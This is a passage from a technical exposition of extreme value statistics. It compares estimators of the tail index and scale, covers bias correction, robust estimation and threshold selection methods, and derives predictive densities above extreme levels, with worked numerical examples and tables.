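(1 − γ)(2 − γ)²(1 − γ + 2γ²) / [(1 − 2γ)(3 − 2γ)] / k

The variance of the probability-weighted moment estimator of γ grows without limit as γ approaches 1/2. The method does well for moderate tails. At γ = 0.2 its variance is 1.46/k, compared with 1.44/k for maximum likelihood. The formulas need no numerical search. The two averages they use are linear in the observations, so their distributions are often close to normal with as few as 20 observations.

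### Maximum likelihood

Under the generalised Pareto distribution, the density of one excess y is

h(y) = (1/σ) × (1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ − 1)

and the likelihood is the product of this density over the k excesses. Setting its derivatives to zero gives two equations, which Drees, Ferreira and de Haan (2004), in *On Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Extreme Value Index*, simplify for γ ≠ 0 to

average of log(1 + γY_i/σ) = γ

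average of 1/(1 + γY_i/σ) = 1/(1 + γ)

The likelihood equations have no closed-form solution, but they can be solved by searching over one unknown, the ratio γ/σ. For any trial ratio, the first equation gives γ, and dividing γ by the ratio gives σ. A computer can therefore try different ratios and keep the one with the highest likelihood. The equations contain only excesses, so adding a constant to all the data does not change the estimates.

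For the five numbers, the estimates are γ = 0.00 and σ = 29.0, which give an exponential tail. Drees and colleagues show that γ = 0 solves the equations if and only if half the average squared excess equals the square of the average excess. Here these are 841.4 and 841.0, so the estimate of γ is close to zero.

The standard error at γ = 0 is 1/√5 = 0.45, so a symmetric 95% interval runs from −0.88 to 0.88 and just misses the true value of 1. A 95% interval built from the likelihood includes it, because the log-likelihood is only 0.57 lower at γ = 1 than at its maximum and the interval allows a drop of 1.92. Belzile and Davison warn that the normal approximation may be poor in small samples and that the estimates can have a large bias, and both problems are visible here.

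Textbook likelihood theory does not directly cover this model because γ can be negative. When it is, the excess has an upper limit of −σ/γ, which depends on the parameters being estimated. Any pair of parameters that puts this limit below the largest observed excess has zero likelihood, so a numerical search can reach the boundary of the region where the likelihood is positive.

If γ is below −1, the likelihood has no maximum, because the power in the density is negative and the density rises to infinity at the upper limit. With γ = −2, for example, the upper limit falls towards the largest excess, 83.3, as σ falls towards 166.7. The density at that excess then grows without bound while the other four densities stay positive, so the likelihood also grows without bound. Maximising it over all values of γ would therefore always give a tail that ends at the largest observation. The standard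 remedy is to search only values of γ above some lower bound.

The usual lower bound on γ is −1/2, because below it the estimation errors are no longer approximately normal. The largest of k excesses typically lies within a distance of order k^γ of the upper limit. If γ is above −1/2, this distance shrinks more slowly than 1/√k, the usual rate for estimation errors, and no single observation dominates. If γ is below −1/2, the largest observation locates the limit more precisely than all the others together. The Fisher information, which measures how much one observation contributes to estimating the parameters and whose inverse gives the variance, becomes infinite at γ = −1/2. The Milan estimate of −0.34 is above this bound, though not by a wide margin.

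Richard Smith developed the large-sample theory for γ > −1/2 in the 1980s. Drees and colleagues gave a simpler proof under weaker conditions for the common case in which the threshold is an order statistic. They showed that the likelihood equations have a solution near the true values, and that its estimate of the tail index has asymptotic variance (1 + γ)²/k. When the generalised Pareto model is exact and both parameters are unknown, no regular estimator that uses only the excesses has a smaller asymptotic variance.

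The proof showed that a good solution exists, but a likelihood can have several peaks, and software reports the highest one it finds, which may not be that solution. Einmahl and colleagues partly resolved this problem in 2022 by ruling out a second peak in a small region around the true parameter values. This region shrinks as the sample grows.

Dombry, Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Asymptotic theory for Bayesian inference and prediction*, bounded the log-likelihood over the whole region γ > −1/2, σ > 0. They showed that outside any small fixed neighbourhood of the true parameters, it stays below its value at the true parameters by at least a constant amount per observation. The global maximiser is therefore consistent, with errors of order 1/√k, and is unique with probability tending to one. They also proved that it is asymptotically normal.

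The result assumes independent observations, the second-order condition, and a k that grows slowly enough for the approximation error to stay comparable with the sampling error. It justifies what practitioners already did with large samples, but it does not establish how large k must be before a second peak becomes unlikely.

### Why the errors in γ and σ go together

In the earlier fits to the Milan temperatures, maximum likelihood gave γ = −0.34 and σ = 1.65, and weighted averages gave γ = −0.29 and σ = 1.59. The fit with the higher tail index has the lower scale, which is typical because the data determine the average excess, σ/(1 − γ), much better than either parameter. The average excess is 1.23°C in both fits.

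For maximum likelihood with a fixed threshold, Smith's covariance matrix for the error in γ and the relative error in σ is 1/k times

| | γ | σ (relative error) |
|---|---|---|
| γ | (1 + γ)² | −(1 + γ) |
| σ (relative error) | −(1 + γ) | 2(1 + γ) |

The correlation between the estimates of γ and σ is therefore −1/√(2(1 + γ)), which is −0.71 for a light tail (γ = 0) and −0.87 at γ = −0.34. With 169 hot days, the standard error of γ is 0.66/13 = 0.05 and that of σ is about 0.15. The two fits to the Milan data differ by about one standard error in γ and less than half a standard error in σ, so the data give little reason to prefer either.

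If the threshold is the (k+1)th largest observation instead of a fixed level, the relative variance of the estimated σ rises to (2 + 2γ + γ²)/k. Drees and colleagues explain that the extra γ² arises because the threshold varies from sample to sample, and the true scale changes with it at the rate γ. The variance of the estimated γ is the same for both kinds of threshold.

Because the errors in γ and σ are negatively correlated, moderately high levels are easier to estimate than the separate standard errors suggest. The two Milan fits both give a 21% chance that a day above 34°C will also pass 36°C, but they give chances of 0.6% and 1.1% that it will pass 38°C. Treating the errors in γ and σ as independent gives the wrong uncertainty for a forecast.

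### How the methods compare

The table gives k times the asymptotic variance of the estimated tail index. For Pickands' estimator, k = 4m.

| Method | Valid for | γ = −0.25 | γ = 0 | γ = 0.25 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | γ > 0 | – | – | 0.06 | 1.0 |
| Pickands | all γ | 12.4 | 13.0 | 13.9 | 18.7 |
| Moment | all γ | 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 2.0 |
| Probability-weighted moments | γ < 1/2 | 1.66 | 1.33 | 1.61 | – |
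| Maximum likelihood | γ > −1/2 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 4.0 |

Maximum likelihood is clearly the most precise method for short tails. For heavy tails, the moment estimator has a smaller variance, but like Hill's estimator, it achieves this by relying on the zero point of the data.

The table below shows the results for the five numbers, with standard errors calculated from these formulas at the estimated γ. The last column is the level that one in 100 exceedances should pass.

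| Method | γ | Standard error | σ | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1 | – | 16.7 | 1,667 |
| Hill | 0.83 | 0.37 | 13.9 | 777 |
| Pickands, m = 1 | 1.00 | 2.2 | 16.7 | 1,667 |
| Moment | 0.26 | 0.46 | 13.9 | 139 |
| Probability-weighted, weights i/k | −1.22 | 1.1 | 64.4 | 69 |
| Probability-weighted, weights (i − 1)/(k − 1) | 0.43 | 0.95 | 16.5 | 257 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.00 | 0.45 | 29.0 | 150 |

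Five observations are too few to fit a tail, and Belzile and Davison suggest at least 20 or so. Still, the spread from 69 to 1,667 shows how much a small-sample forecast can depend on the choice of method.

The estimates are also biased, because real tails are not exactly Pareto or generalised Pareto. For example, the distribution P(X > x) = 1/(1 + x²) has γ = 1/2, and one observation in ten exceeds a threshold of 3. The formulas in *Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator*, a set of course notes, imply that at this threshold Hill's estimate is on average about 0.03 too high and the maximum likelihood estimate about 0.02 too low. With 100 exceedances the standard errors are 0.05 and 0.15, so Hill's estimator is much more accurate here.

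Adding 3 to every observation leaves maximum likelihood unaffected but lowers the average of Hill's estimate to 0.32. The standard error of Hill's estimate also shrinks, so it does not reveal the drop. Hill's estimator is therefore a good choice when there are strong grounds for a power law measured from a known zero, but risky otherwise.

Belzile and Davison compared several methods on summer rainfall in Padova from 1878 to 2016, using 3,311 daily totals above 2 mm. Estimates from maximum likelihood and from L-moments, which are combinations of probability-weighted moments, were nearly identical and close to those of a Bayesian analysis. Hill's estimator gave very large 100-year return levels when it used many observations. The maximum likelihood estimates of γ changed noticeably with the threshold, but the return levels computed from them stayed roughly constant, as expected from the negative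 correlation between γ and σ.

A recent estimator of the tail index by Oorschot, Segers and Zhou changes smoothly with the threshold and does not depend on the data's zero point or units. It is undefined when observations are tied, which is common in rounded data, and it does not yet come with matching estimates of the scale and return levels.

Maximum likelihood is a sensible default for most environmental data. It works across the realistic range of γ, its estimates of the tail index and scale don't depend on where zero is set on the measurement scale, and it extends easily to models whose parameters change with time or other conditions. Probability-weighted moments are a reasonable check when the sample is small and γ is well below 1/2.

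### Removing bias

Much recent research tries to keep Hill's small variance and remove its bias. The average error of Hill's estimator is about A(n/k)/(1 − ρ), where A is now the second-order function for the logarithms of the return levels. In a large class of heavy-tailed models A(v) = γβv^ρ, with a constant β and a negative ρ. A correction by Caeiro and colleagues estimates β and ρ and subtracts the error:

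γ_corrected = γ_Hill × [1 − β/(1 − ρ) × (n/k)^ρ]

The distribution with tail probability P(X > x) = 1/(1 + x²) has β = 1 and ρ = −1. When one observation in ten exceeds the threshold, Hill's estimate averages 0.527, and multiplying by the correction factor of 0.95 gives 0.500. Even when half of the sample exceeds the threshold, the correction reduces the average from 0.69 to 0.52. The asymptotic variance remains γ²/k if β and ρ are estimated from a much larger part of the sample than the k observations used for γ.

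Henriques-Rodrigues, Caeiro and Gomes (2026), in *Nonlinear Reduced-Bias Extreme Value Index Estimators*, extend this approach in two ways. First, they use more general averages of the log-excesses, with a tuning parameter p, where p = 1 gives Hill's estimator. In one family, raising p from 1 to 2 doubles the variance but, when ρ = −1, halves the bias left to correct. Second, they replace the factor 1 − x in the correction with 2 − exp(x), which is almost the same for small x but gives a stronger correction for large x. In the example with half of the sample above the threshold, this changes the corrected average from 0.52 to 0.496, closer to the true value of 0.5.

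In their theoretical comparisons, the new estimators are more efficient over large ranges of p and ρ, especially when ρ is moderately negative, but the gains fade as ρ approaches zero. Their simulations show improvements that depend on the distribution and on p. They accept Caeiro and Gomes's earlier finding that no estimator of this type is best for all models and thresholds.

The example above used the true β and ρ, which are unknown in practice. Belzile and Davison's doubts about estimating second-order quantities apply to both. The correction is least effective for tails that approach their limit slowly, where it is most needed. The corrected estimators still require γ > 0.

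### Guarding against bad data

An extreme value may be a recording error. If a misplaced decimal point changes the largest of the five numbers from 100 to 1,000, Hill's estimate rises from 0.83 to 1.29, and the maximum likelihood estimate rises from 0.00 to 1.56.

Robust estimators limit the influence of such values. A common approach minimises the density power divergence, a measure of the distance between the data and the model with a tuning parameter α ≥ 0. The estimating equations weight each observation's contribution by the fitted density at that observation raised to the power α, so values that are very unlikely under the fitted model count for little. With α = 0, all contributions count equally and the method is ordinary maximum likelihood. Raising α gives more protection but increases the variance of the estimates when the data are clean.

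Hill's estimator can also change sharply when k increases by one, so its plot against k zigzags. To address this, Mancer, Necir and Meraghni (2025) add weights that depend on an observation's rank in *Robust and Smooth Estimation of the Extreme Tail Index*. They prove that the resulting estimator is consistent and asymptotically normal for Pareto-type tails.

*Robust Tail Index Estimation under Random Censoring via Minimum Density Power Divergence* (2025) tests a related estimator on simulated data in which some values are censored, so only a lower bound for them is known. Contamination made the classical estimators severely biased and unstable, and they got worse quickly as k grew. With a tail index of 0.5, the robust estimates with α of at least 0.3 were nearly constant over a wide range of k. *Robust and non asymptotic estimation of probability weighted moments* (2023) proposes a robust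 estimator of these moments with error bounds that hold for finite samples, including in heavy-tailed cases where earlier work had only large-sample results.

Robust estimators reduce the influence of observations far from the rest, which in this field may be the most informative in the record. The five excesses come from a tail with γ = 1, in which one exceedance in 60 is above 1,000, so a reading of 1,000 could well be genuine. A robust estimator would discount it even if it were genuine, and would then understate the risk. Robust methods suit data with known quality problems, and a large gap between a robust estimate and an ordinary one is a good reason to check the largest observations individually.

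## How many of the largest observations should be used?

Every estimator of the tail index and scale requires a choice of k, the number of observations above the threshold. A low threshold keeps many observations, so the estimates vary little from sample to sample, but they are biased because the excesses do not closely follow a generalised Pareto distribution. A high threshold reduces this bias but increases the sampling error because fewer observations remain. For Hill's estimator, there is an explicit formula for the k that balances bias and sampling error, but it depends on quantities that are unknown in practice.

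### The best k for Hill's estimator

The mean squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. For Hill's estimator in large samples this is

(A(n/k)/(1 − ρ))² + γ²/k

where A and ρ come from the second-order condition and describe how fast the tail approaches its limiting form. Suppose that A(v) = γβv^ρ with ρ below zero, as in the bias corrections above, and write r for |ρ|. Dividing by γ² gives

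β²(k/n)^(2r)/(1 + r)² + 1/k

The first term rises with k and the second falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best k:

k = [(1 + r)²/(2rβ²)]^(1/(1 + 2r)) × n^(2r/(1 + 2r))

When ρ = −1 and β = 1, the number of largest observations to use is 1.26n^(2/3). For 10,000 observations, this is about 585, compared with about 460 without the constant 1.26.

The distribution P(X > x) = 1/(1 + x²) has these values of ρ and β, with γ = 1/2. For 10,000 observations, the formula gives the following errors.

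| k | Bias | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.001 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| 585 | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.030 |
| 2,000 | 0.050 | 0.011 | 0.051 |

Any k between about 360 and 890 gives an error within 10% of the smallest possible, so an approximate value would be good enough.

The best proportion of the sample to keep shrinks as the sample grows, from 5.9% of 10,000 observations to 1.3% of a million. Belzile and Davison therefore reject rules that keep a fixed proportion, such as the top 10%.

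The best k also depends on the estimator. For this distribution, maximum likelihood has nine times the variance of Hill's estimator but a smaller bias, and the same calculation gives a best k of about 1,700 for maximum likelihood.

### Why the formula is hard to use

The formula needs ρ and β, and the best k is sensitive to both. With 10,000 observations and β = 1, the best k is 150 if ρ = −1/2, 585 if ρ = −1 and about 1,860 if ρ = −2. Estimates of ρ and β are unreliable, and making them also requires choosing how many observations to use.

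Belzile and Davison report that methods that fix ρ, often at −1, tend to be more stable, even though the fixed value is generally wrong. The resulting loss of accuracy can be tolerable. For example, if a statistician assumes −1 when the true value is −1/2, and so uses 585 observations instead of 150, the root mean squared error is 44% larger than necessary.

### Reading the threshold off a plot

Most practitioners have chosen thresholds by eye. A Hill plot shows Hill's estimate against k, and the usual advice is to pick a k from a stretch where the curve is flat. The curve is often very rough, and neighbouring points share nearly all their data, so flat stretches can arise by chance.

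A Hill plot can also be flat at the wrong value. Exponential data have a tail index of zero, but Hill's estimate averages about 0.26 for the top 100 of 2,000 observations and 0.23 for the top 60. The difference is about the size of the usual standard error, 0.03, so a reader could easily see a plateau and report a heavy tail. For the summer rainfall in Padova, the Hill plot looks stable at around 0.3 for up to about 150 exceedances, while maximum likelihood gives much lower values.

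The mean-excess plot, which shows the average excess against the threshold, should become a straight line where the generalised Pareto model holds. Each point at the right-hand end is an average of only a few observations, and the plot can mislead badly when the tail is very heavy. If γ is 1 or more, the true average excess is infinite, even though any sample gives a finite value. The five evenly spaced quantiles used earlier come from a tail with γ = 1, but their average excess rises from 29 at a threshold of 16.7 to 50 at a threshold of 50. That is a slope of 0.63, which would imply γ = 0.39.

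The results on the mean-excess plot in *Weak limits for exploratory plots in the analysis of extremes* (2010) require a finite mean. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) describes the plot as having limited value for heavy tails and proposes a replacement that works for any continuous loss distribution.

A parameter-stability plot shows the estimated γ with a confidence interval at each threshold. The reader looks for the lowest threshold whose estimate is consistent with those at all higher thresholds. The intervals widen as the threshold rises, until they are consistent with almost any value, which favours thresholds that are too low. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (Murphy, Tawn and Varty, 2023) gives an example with 1,000 simulated values for which the model is exact above 1.0. Going by the plot's intervals,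 any threshold above 0.3 would be acceptable.

The real-data example is 154 peak flows of the River Nidd in Yorkshire, a data set known to be difficult. Low thresholds give an estimate of γ of about 0.5, a very heavy tail, and high thresholds give about −0.5, a very short one. No part of the plot is stable enough for choosing a threshold.

### Four ways to automate the choice

Automated methods choose the number of observations without relying on a person's judgement, which makes them essential for anyone with hundreds of series to analyse. They differ mainly in what they try to minimise.

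A bootstrap draws new samples from the data, with replacement, to see how an estimate varies. *Using a Bootstrap Method to Choose the Sample Fraction* (Danielsson, de Haan and colleagues, 2000) uses a **double bootstrap** to find the k with the smallest mean squared error for Hill's estimator, without knowing ρ. This error can't be computed directly because it depends on the true γ, so the method replaces it with the difference between two estimators of γ. One is Hill's estimator, M1, which is the average of the log-excesses. The other is M2/(2M1), where M2 is the average of the squared log-excesses.

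1. Draw many samples of size n₁, smaller than n. For each k, average (M2 − 2M1²)² over the samples, and call the k with the lowest average k₁.
2. Repeat this with samples of size n₂ = n₁²/n to get k₂.
3. Calculate k₁²/k₂ and multiply it by a correction factor, which depends on ρ and which k₁ and n₁ are enough to estimate.

The last step works because the best k grows as a power of the sample size. If the best k is c × n^a, then k₁²/k₂ = c × (n₁²/n₂)^a, which equals c × n^a because n₂ = n₁²/n. With 10,000 observations and n₁ = 2,000, for example, n₂ is 400. The k that minimises the disagreement is larger than the k that minimises the error, so a correction factor is needed, which is 0.63 when ρ = −1.

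The method assumes a heavy tail and a large sample, and its results on real data can be odd. In Belzile and Davison's comparison, it kept 1,262 of 2,167 Danish fire losses but only 10 of 4,147 rainfall totals from Fort Collins. Murphy and colleagues found that it did considerably worse than the other methods they tested, although their software fixed n₁ at 0.9n, whereas Danielsson and colleagues search for the best value.

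**Sequential goodness-of-fit tests.** Bader, Yan and Zhang's *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2016) looks for the lowest threshold above which the data fit the model adequately. The procedure fits a generalised Pareto distribution at each candidate threshold, then compares the fitted and observed distributions with a test such as Anderson–Darling, which gives a p-value. Testing many thresholds produces some false rejections, so a stopping rule has to combine the p-values. One such rule, ForwardStop, averages −log(1 − p) from the lowest threshold up to each candidate. It finds the highest threshold where this average is below a chosen level such as 0.05, then rejects that threshold and all lower ones. The paper used this approach to map extreme rainfall at hundreds of sites in the western United States.

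ForwardStop's guarantee requires independent p-values. Belzile and Davison point out that its proof does not hold here, because the tests reuse the same largest observations. A high threshold may also pass because a test on 30 excesses can detect only a gross misfit. Rounded data cause further problems because the software compares them with unrounded simulated data.

In *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty*, Northrop, Attalides and Jonathan (2015) use cross-validation to judge a threshold by how well the model fitted with it predicts extreme observations left out of the fit.

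1. Take a set of candidate thresholds and use the highest, v, for validation.
2. For each candidate, leave out one observation, fit the model to the rest, and calculate the predictive density of the missing value. If the value is below v, only the probability of being below v counts.
3. Repeat this for every observation and add up the logarithms of the results.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest total.

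The common level v makes the comparison fair because every candidate threshold is judged on the same events. The predictions average over plausible parameter values instead of using a single estimate. If a single estimate were used and γ were negative, one observation above the estimated upper limit would have zero density and rule out the threshold.

For 628 storms in the North Sea, the method favoured thresholds that 65 to 75% of the storm wave heights exceeded. For 315 storms in the Gulf of Mexico, where v affected the choice more, it favoured much higher thresholds, which 30 to 40% of the wave heights exceeded. In *Where does the tail begin*, Hoga (2019) also chooses k by the quality of the resulting forecasts, and applies this to high quantiles of losses on five American stocks.

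**Quantile discrepancy.** Murphy and colleagues measure how far the quantiles of the fitted model are from those of the data.

1. At each candidate threshold, draw 100 bootstrap samples of the excesses.
2. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to each one.
3. Calculate the average absolute difference between the fitted quantiles and the sample's own quantiles at 500 evenly spaced probabilities.
4. Average over the bootstrap samples, and choose the threshold with the smallest result.

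The discrepancy is large when the threshold is too low, because the model fits badly, and also when it is too high, because with few excesses the bootstrap samples and their fits vary a lot. Using only the original sample would remove much of the penalty for high thresholds, and Murphy and colleagues found that it led to higher and more variable thresholds.

### How well the automated methods do

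Murphy and colleagues compared their method with cross-validation and Wadsworth's test, which checks whether changes in the estimated γ between successive thresholds look like random noise. They simulated 500 samples from each distribution. The table gives the root mean squared error for a level far beyond the data, exceeded on average once in 100n observations.

| Simulated data | n | Quantile discrepancy | Wadsworth's test | Cross-validation |
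|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in the density at the true threshold | 1,200 | 2.45 | 2.72 | 7.10 |
| Smooth density, exact model above 1.0 | 1,000 | 3.04 | 4.49 | 5.57 |
| Normal | 2,000 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Normal | 20,000 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Quantile discrepancy has the smallest error in three of the four rows, but the evidence in its favour is weaker than this suggests. Murphy and colleagues attribute much of their method's success at finding the true threshold to the jump in the density, and Belzile and Davison object that real data rarely change so sharply. On normal data, which have no true threshold, the differences are small and cross-validation has the smallest error with the larger sample.

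Belzile and Davison's own 2026 study avoids most of this problem by using 16 distributions, few of which have a sharp change. They generated samples of 2,000 observations and applied 18 procedures, all with candidate thresholds between the 0.8 and 0.98 quantiles, to estimate the 0.999 quantile. Their benchmark was an "oracle" that uses the true value to pick the candidate giving the closest estimate.

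No procedure was best for every distribution. For exponential data, the typical error was between 1.6 and 2.0 times the oracle's, depending on the procedure. For a very heavy-tailed distribution that approaches its limit slowly, it was between 3.5 and 5.4 times. The type of tail therefore mattered more than the procedure. Many procedures most often chose the lowest candidate threshold, the 0.8 quantile, but the fitted generalised Pareto distribution is already close to most of these tails at that level. Cross-validation was among the better procedures, as was a 2025 variant of quantile discrepancy by Collings and colleagues that gives more weight to the upper tail.

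For rainfall in Padova, procedures based on the generalised Pareto distribution kept between 34 and 663 exceedances, but their estimates of the 100-year return level only ranged from 108 to 125 mm. Procedures for heavy tails, most of them using Hill's estimator, gave estimates from 48 to 348 mm. A poor choice of threshold therefore has a limited effect on the estimated 100-year level with maximum likelihood, but users of Hill's estimator need to choose k more carefully.

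Research on Hill's estimator has therefore continued. Schneider, Krajina and Krivobokova (2019), in *Threshold Selection in Univariate Extreme Value Analysis*, introduced two procedures with no settings for the user to choose. One estimates the mean squared error as a smooth function of k, and it did well on heavy tails in Belzile and Davison's study. *Adaptive tail index estimation* (2025) searches a short, logarithmically spaced list of values of k and proves error bounds without any second-order condition. This is an advance in theory, because the second-order condition is the assumption users are least able to check. In the paper's simulations, the method beat two earlier ones on badly behaved distributions.

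### Why the usual confidence interval is too narrow

Analysts traditionally choose the threshold first and then treat it as known. Wadsworth and Tawn (2012) note in *Likelihood-based procedures for threshold diagnostics and uncertainty in extreme value modelling* that the results are sensitive to this choice. Because the analyst chooses the threshold by looking at the data, a new sample would probably lead to a different threshold, and so to a different γ and return level. The usual confidence interval leaves out this variation because it describes only how the estimates would vary across new samples if the threshold stayed the same.

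Murphy and colleagues measured the effect and proposed a remedy. They draw 200 bootstrap samples from the whole data set and choose a new threshold for each. From each fitted model, they then simulate 200 sets of excesses and refit the model to each set. This gives 40,000 estimates of the return level, whose spread determines the interval. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true level in 500 simulated samples.

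| Simulated data | Level exceeded once in | Threshold treated as known | Threshold chosen afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth density, n = 1,000 | 1,000 | 83% | 95% |
| | 10,000 | 80% | 95% |
| | 100,000 | 79% | 94% |
| Normal, n = 2,000 | 2,000 | 75% | 87% |
| | 20,000 | 62% | 81% |
| | 200,000 | 51% | 76% |

For the smooth density, the remedy works almost perfectly, but it makes the intervals 48 to 62% wider. For normal data it helps, but not enough, because every available threshold gives a biased fit and repeating the choice among them cannot reveal the bias they share.

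For the River Nidd, quantile discrepancy selected a threshold of 67.1 cubic metres per second, which keeps about 97% of the recorded peaks. The resulting estimate of γ was 0.26. Allowing for the choice of threshold widened the interval for the 100-year return level by a factor of 1.38 and the interval for the 1,000-year level by a factor of 1.52.

Northrop and colleagues average the predictive distributions from all the candidate thresholds instead of choosing one. Each threshold's weight is proportional to the exponential of its cross-validation total. If two thresholds predict well but disagree about the far tail, the averaged forecast gives each high level a probability between their two answers. Belzile and Davison found this averaging competitive for every distribution they tried. They also noticed that the weights were often nearly equal, so the data gave little indication of which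 threshold was best, and a forecast based on just one would have hidden that uncertainty.

However, averaging cannot make up for missing data. For the Gulf of Mexico, the forecast at one plausible threshold put the median height of the largest storm waves in 10,000 years at 56.7 metres. The highest value ever recorded in any ocean, using the same measure of wave height, is 20.63 metres.

Another approach is to model the whole distribution, joining a generalised Pareto tail to a separate curve for ordinary values, and to estimate the threshold where they join along with the other parameters. The forecast then includes the uncertainty about the threshold. The drawback is that ordinary values influence the estimated threshold. Belzile and Davison tried two such models on the Padova rainfall, with a Weibull and a gamma distribution below the threshold. Neither described the ordinary days adequately,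 and the estimates of γ were 0.08 and 0.16.

Belzile and Davison also ask whether the search for a threshold is misguided, since most distributions change gradually and have no point where the tail starts. Extended generalised Pareto models allow for this gradual change by adding a parameter that bends the curve near the threshold, so that a lower threshold can be used. The extra parameter is hard to separate from γ, which offsets some of the precision gained from the additional data. For Padova, these models gave much the same 100-year return levels as the ordinary model, with somewhat higher upper confidence limits.

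## How do the estimates become a predictive density above an extreme level?

Once a forecaster has chosen a threshold and estimated γ and σ, the fitted generalised Pareto distribution is a forecast for the next observation above that threshold. Planners usually ask about a much higher level, which few or none of the observations exceed. To make a plug-in forecast, the forecaster treats the two estimates as the true values and derives the distribution of peaks above the higher level. The calculation is short, but small errors in γ cause large errors in the forecast.

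### From the fitted threshold to a higher one

We fit the model at the intermediate threshold, t_I, which an observation should exceed with probability k/n. We do not know this level exactly, so we use the (k+1)th largest observation instead. The standard error of this estimate is about σ/√k, or σ/12 with 150 exceedances.

The extreme threshold, t_E, is the level that an observation exceeds with some smaller probability p. The exceedance ratio τ* is p divided by k/n, so it is the probability that an observation above t_I is also above t_E. Under the fitted model,

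(1 + γ(t_E − t_I)/σ)^(−1/γ) = τ*

and solving for t_E gives

t_E = t_I + σ(τ*^(−γ) − 1)/γ

or t_E = t_I + σ log(1/τ*) when γ = 0. This is the return-level formula with 1/τ* in place of mk/n.

By threshold stability, the excesses over t_E are also generalised Pareto, with the same γ and scale σ + γ(t_E − t_I). Substituting the formula for t_E simplifies this scale to στ*^(−γ). The forecast distribution for a peak above t_E is therefore

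P(X ≤ y, given X > t_E) = 1 − (1 + γτ*^γ(y − t_E)/σ)^(−1/γ)

and its derivative is the predictive density

h(y) = (τ*^γ/σ) × (1 + γτ*^γ(y − t_E)/σ)^(−1/γ − 1).

The density formula in Padoan and Rizzelli's 2025 paper has the factor τ* where it should have τ*^γ. This is a misprint, since the density does not integrate to 1 with τ*. The paper's 2023 draft has the correct scale.

Some forecasters start from a level, such as the top of a flood wall, instead of a probability. They can set t_E to that level, use σ + γ(t_E − t_I) as the scale, and calculate τ* from the first equation.

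### A worked example

Suppose 150 of 3,000 observations (5%) exceed t_I = 10, and the estimates are σ = 4 and γ = 0.25. We want to forecast peaks above the level that 0.1% of observations exceed. Only about three of the 3,000 would be that high, too few to fit a separate model.

1. The exceedance ratio is τ* = 0.001/0.05 = 0.02.
2. Since 0.02^(−0.25) = 2.66, the extreme threshold is t_E = 10 + 4 × 1.66/0.25 = 36.5.
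3. The new scale is 4 × 2.66 = 10.6.
4. The median peak is 36.5 + 10.6 × (0.5^(−0.25) − 1)/0.25 = 44.6.
5. The mean peak is 36.5 + 10.6/(1 − 0.25) = 50.7.
6. The 95th percentile is 36.5 + 10.6 × (0.05^(−0.25) − 1)/0.25 = 84.0.

With 150 exceedances, the standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate of γ is 1.25/√150 = 0.10, so an estimate of 0.35 would have been unsurprising. The table also shows the results for γ = 0.35. In the last column, σ is also 8% lower, because a sample that gives too high an estimate of γ tends to give too low an estimate of σ.

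| | γ = 0.25, σ = 4 | γ = 0.35, σ = 4 | γ = 0.35, σ = 3.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme threshold | 36.5 | 43.5 | 40.8 |
| Scale above it | 10.6 | 15.7 | 14.5 |
| Median peak | 44.6 | 55.8 | 52.2 |
| Mean peak | 50.7 | 67.7 | 63.1 |
| 95th percentile | 84.0 | 126.8 | 117.5 |

Increasing γ by one standard error raises the 95th percentile by half, from 84 to 127. The lower σ offsets less than a quarter of that increase. Yet the fits in the first and last columns are almost indistinguishable where there is plenty of data. Their estimates of the level that 1% of observations exceed are both about 18 and differ by less than 0.1.

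The forecasts diverge because the new scale depends on γ. Adding 0.1 to γ multiplies the new scale by τ*^(−0.1), which is 1.17 when τ* = 0.2 and 1.48 when τ* = 0.02. The same error in γ therefore has a larger effect the further the forecaster extrapolates.

Part of the increase comes from the threshold, which rises from 36.5 to 43.5 because we fixed its probability and not its level. If we instead fix the level at 36.5, raising γ to 0.35 while keeping σ = 4 raises the 95th percentile of peaks above that level to 107. The probability that an observation exceeds 36.5 also rises, from 0.1% to 0.16%. A forecast for an extreme level should therefore make clear whether the level or its probability is fixed.

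### Prediction intervals

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the next peak with a stated probability. Its endpoints are quantiles of the forecast distribution. In the example with γ = 0.25, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles give a 95% interval from 36.8 to 101.0.

The density is highest at the threshold and falls from there, so the shortest 95% interval starts at the threshold and runs from 36.5 to 84.0. It leaves out only the largest 5% of peaks, whereas the equal-tailed interval leaves out the largest 2.5% and the smallest 2.5%. A planner concerned about high values may prefer to quote the upper percentile alone.

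Raising the threshold multiplies the width of these intervals by τ*^(−γ), so they widen when the tail is heavy and narrow when it is short. In the heavy-tailed example, the equal-tailed interval is 24 units wide for peaks above 10 and 64 units wide for peaks above 36.5. For the Milan temperatures, the maximum likelihood fit gives a 95% interval of 34.1 to 37.5°C for days above 34°C.

Padoan and Rizzelli choose higher thresholds for Milan by dividing the remaining distance to the estimated upper limit by 2, 3 or 4. Dividing by c corresponds to τ* = c^(1/γ) and also divides the scale by c. Halving the distance puts the threshold at 36.4°C, which about 0.7% of summer days exceed. With their rounded estimates, the formulas give a 95% interval of about 36.4 to 38.2°C, half as wide as before. Padoan and Rizzelli report a slightly lower upper end, 37.9°C.

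Like the earlier forecast for rainfall, all these intervals leave out the error in the estimates.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks and insurers often summarise the tail of their losses in one number. Value at risk is their name for a high quantile. If the observations in the example are losses, the 99.9% value at risk is the extreme threshold, 36.5. Expected shortfall is the average loss beyond the value at risk, which for a continuous distribution is the mean of the predictive density above it:

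expected shortfall = t_E + στ*^(−γ)/(1 − γ)

Here it is 50.7. A forecaster can therefore calculate both measures from the full predictive distribution. Padoan and Rizzelli prove that the resulting estimates are consistent.

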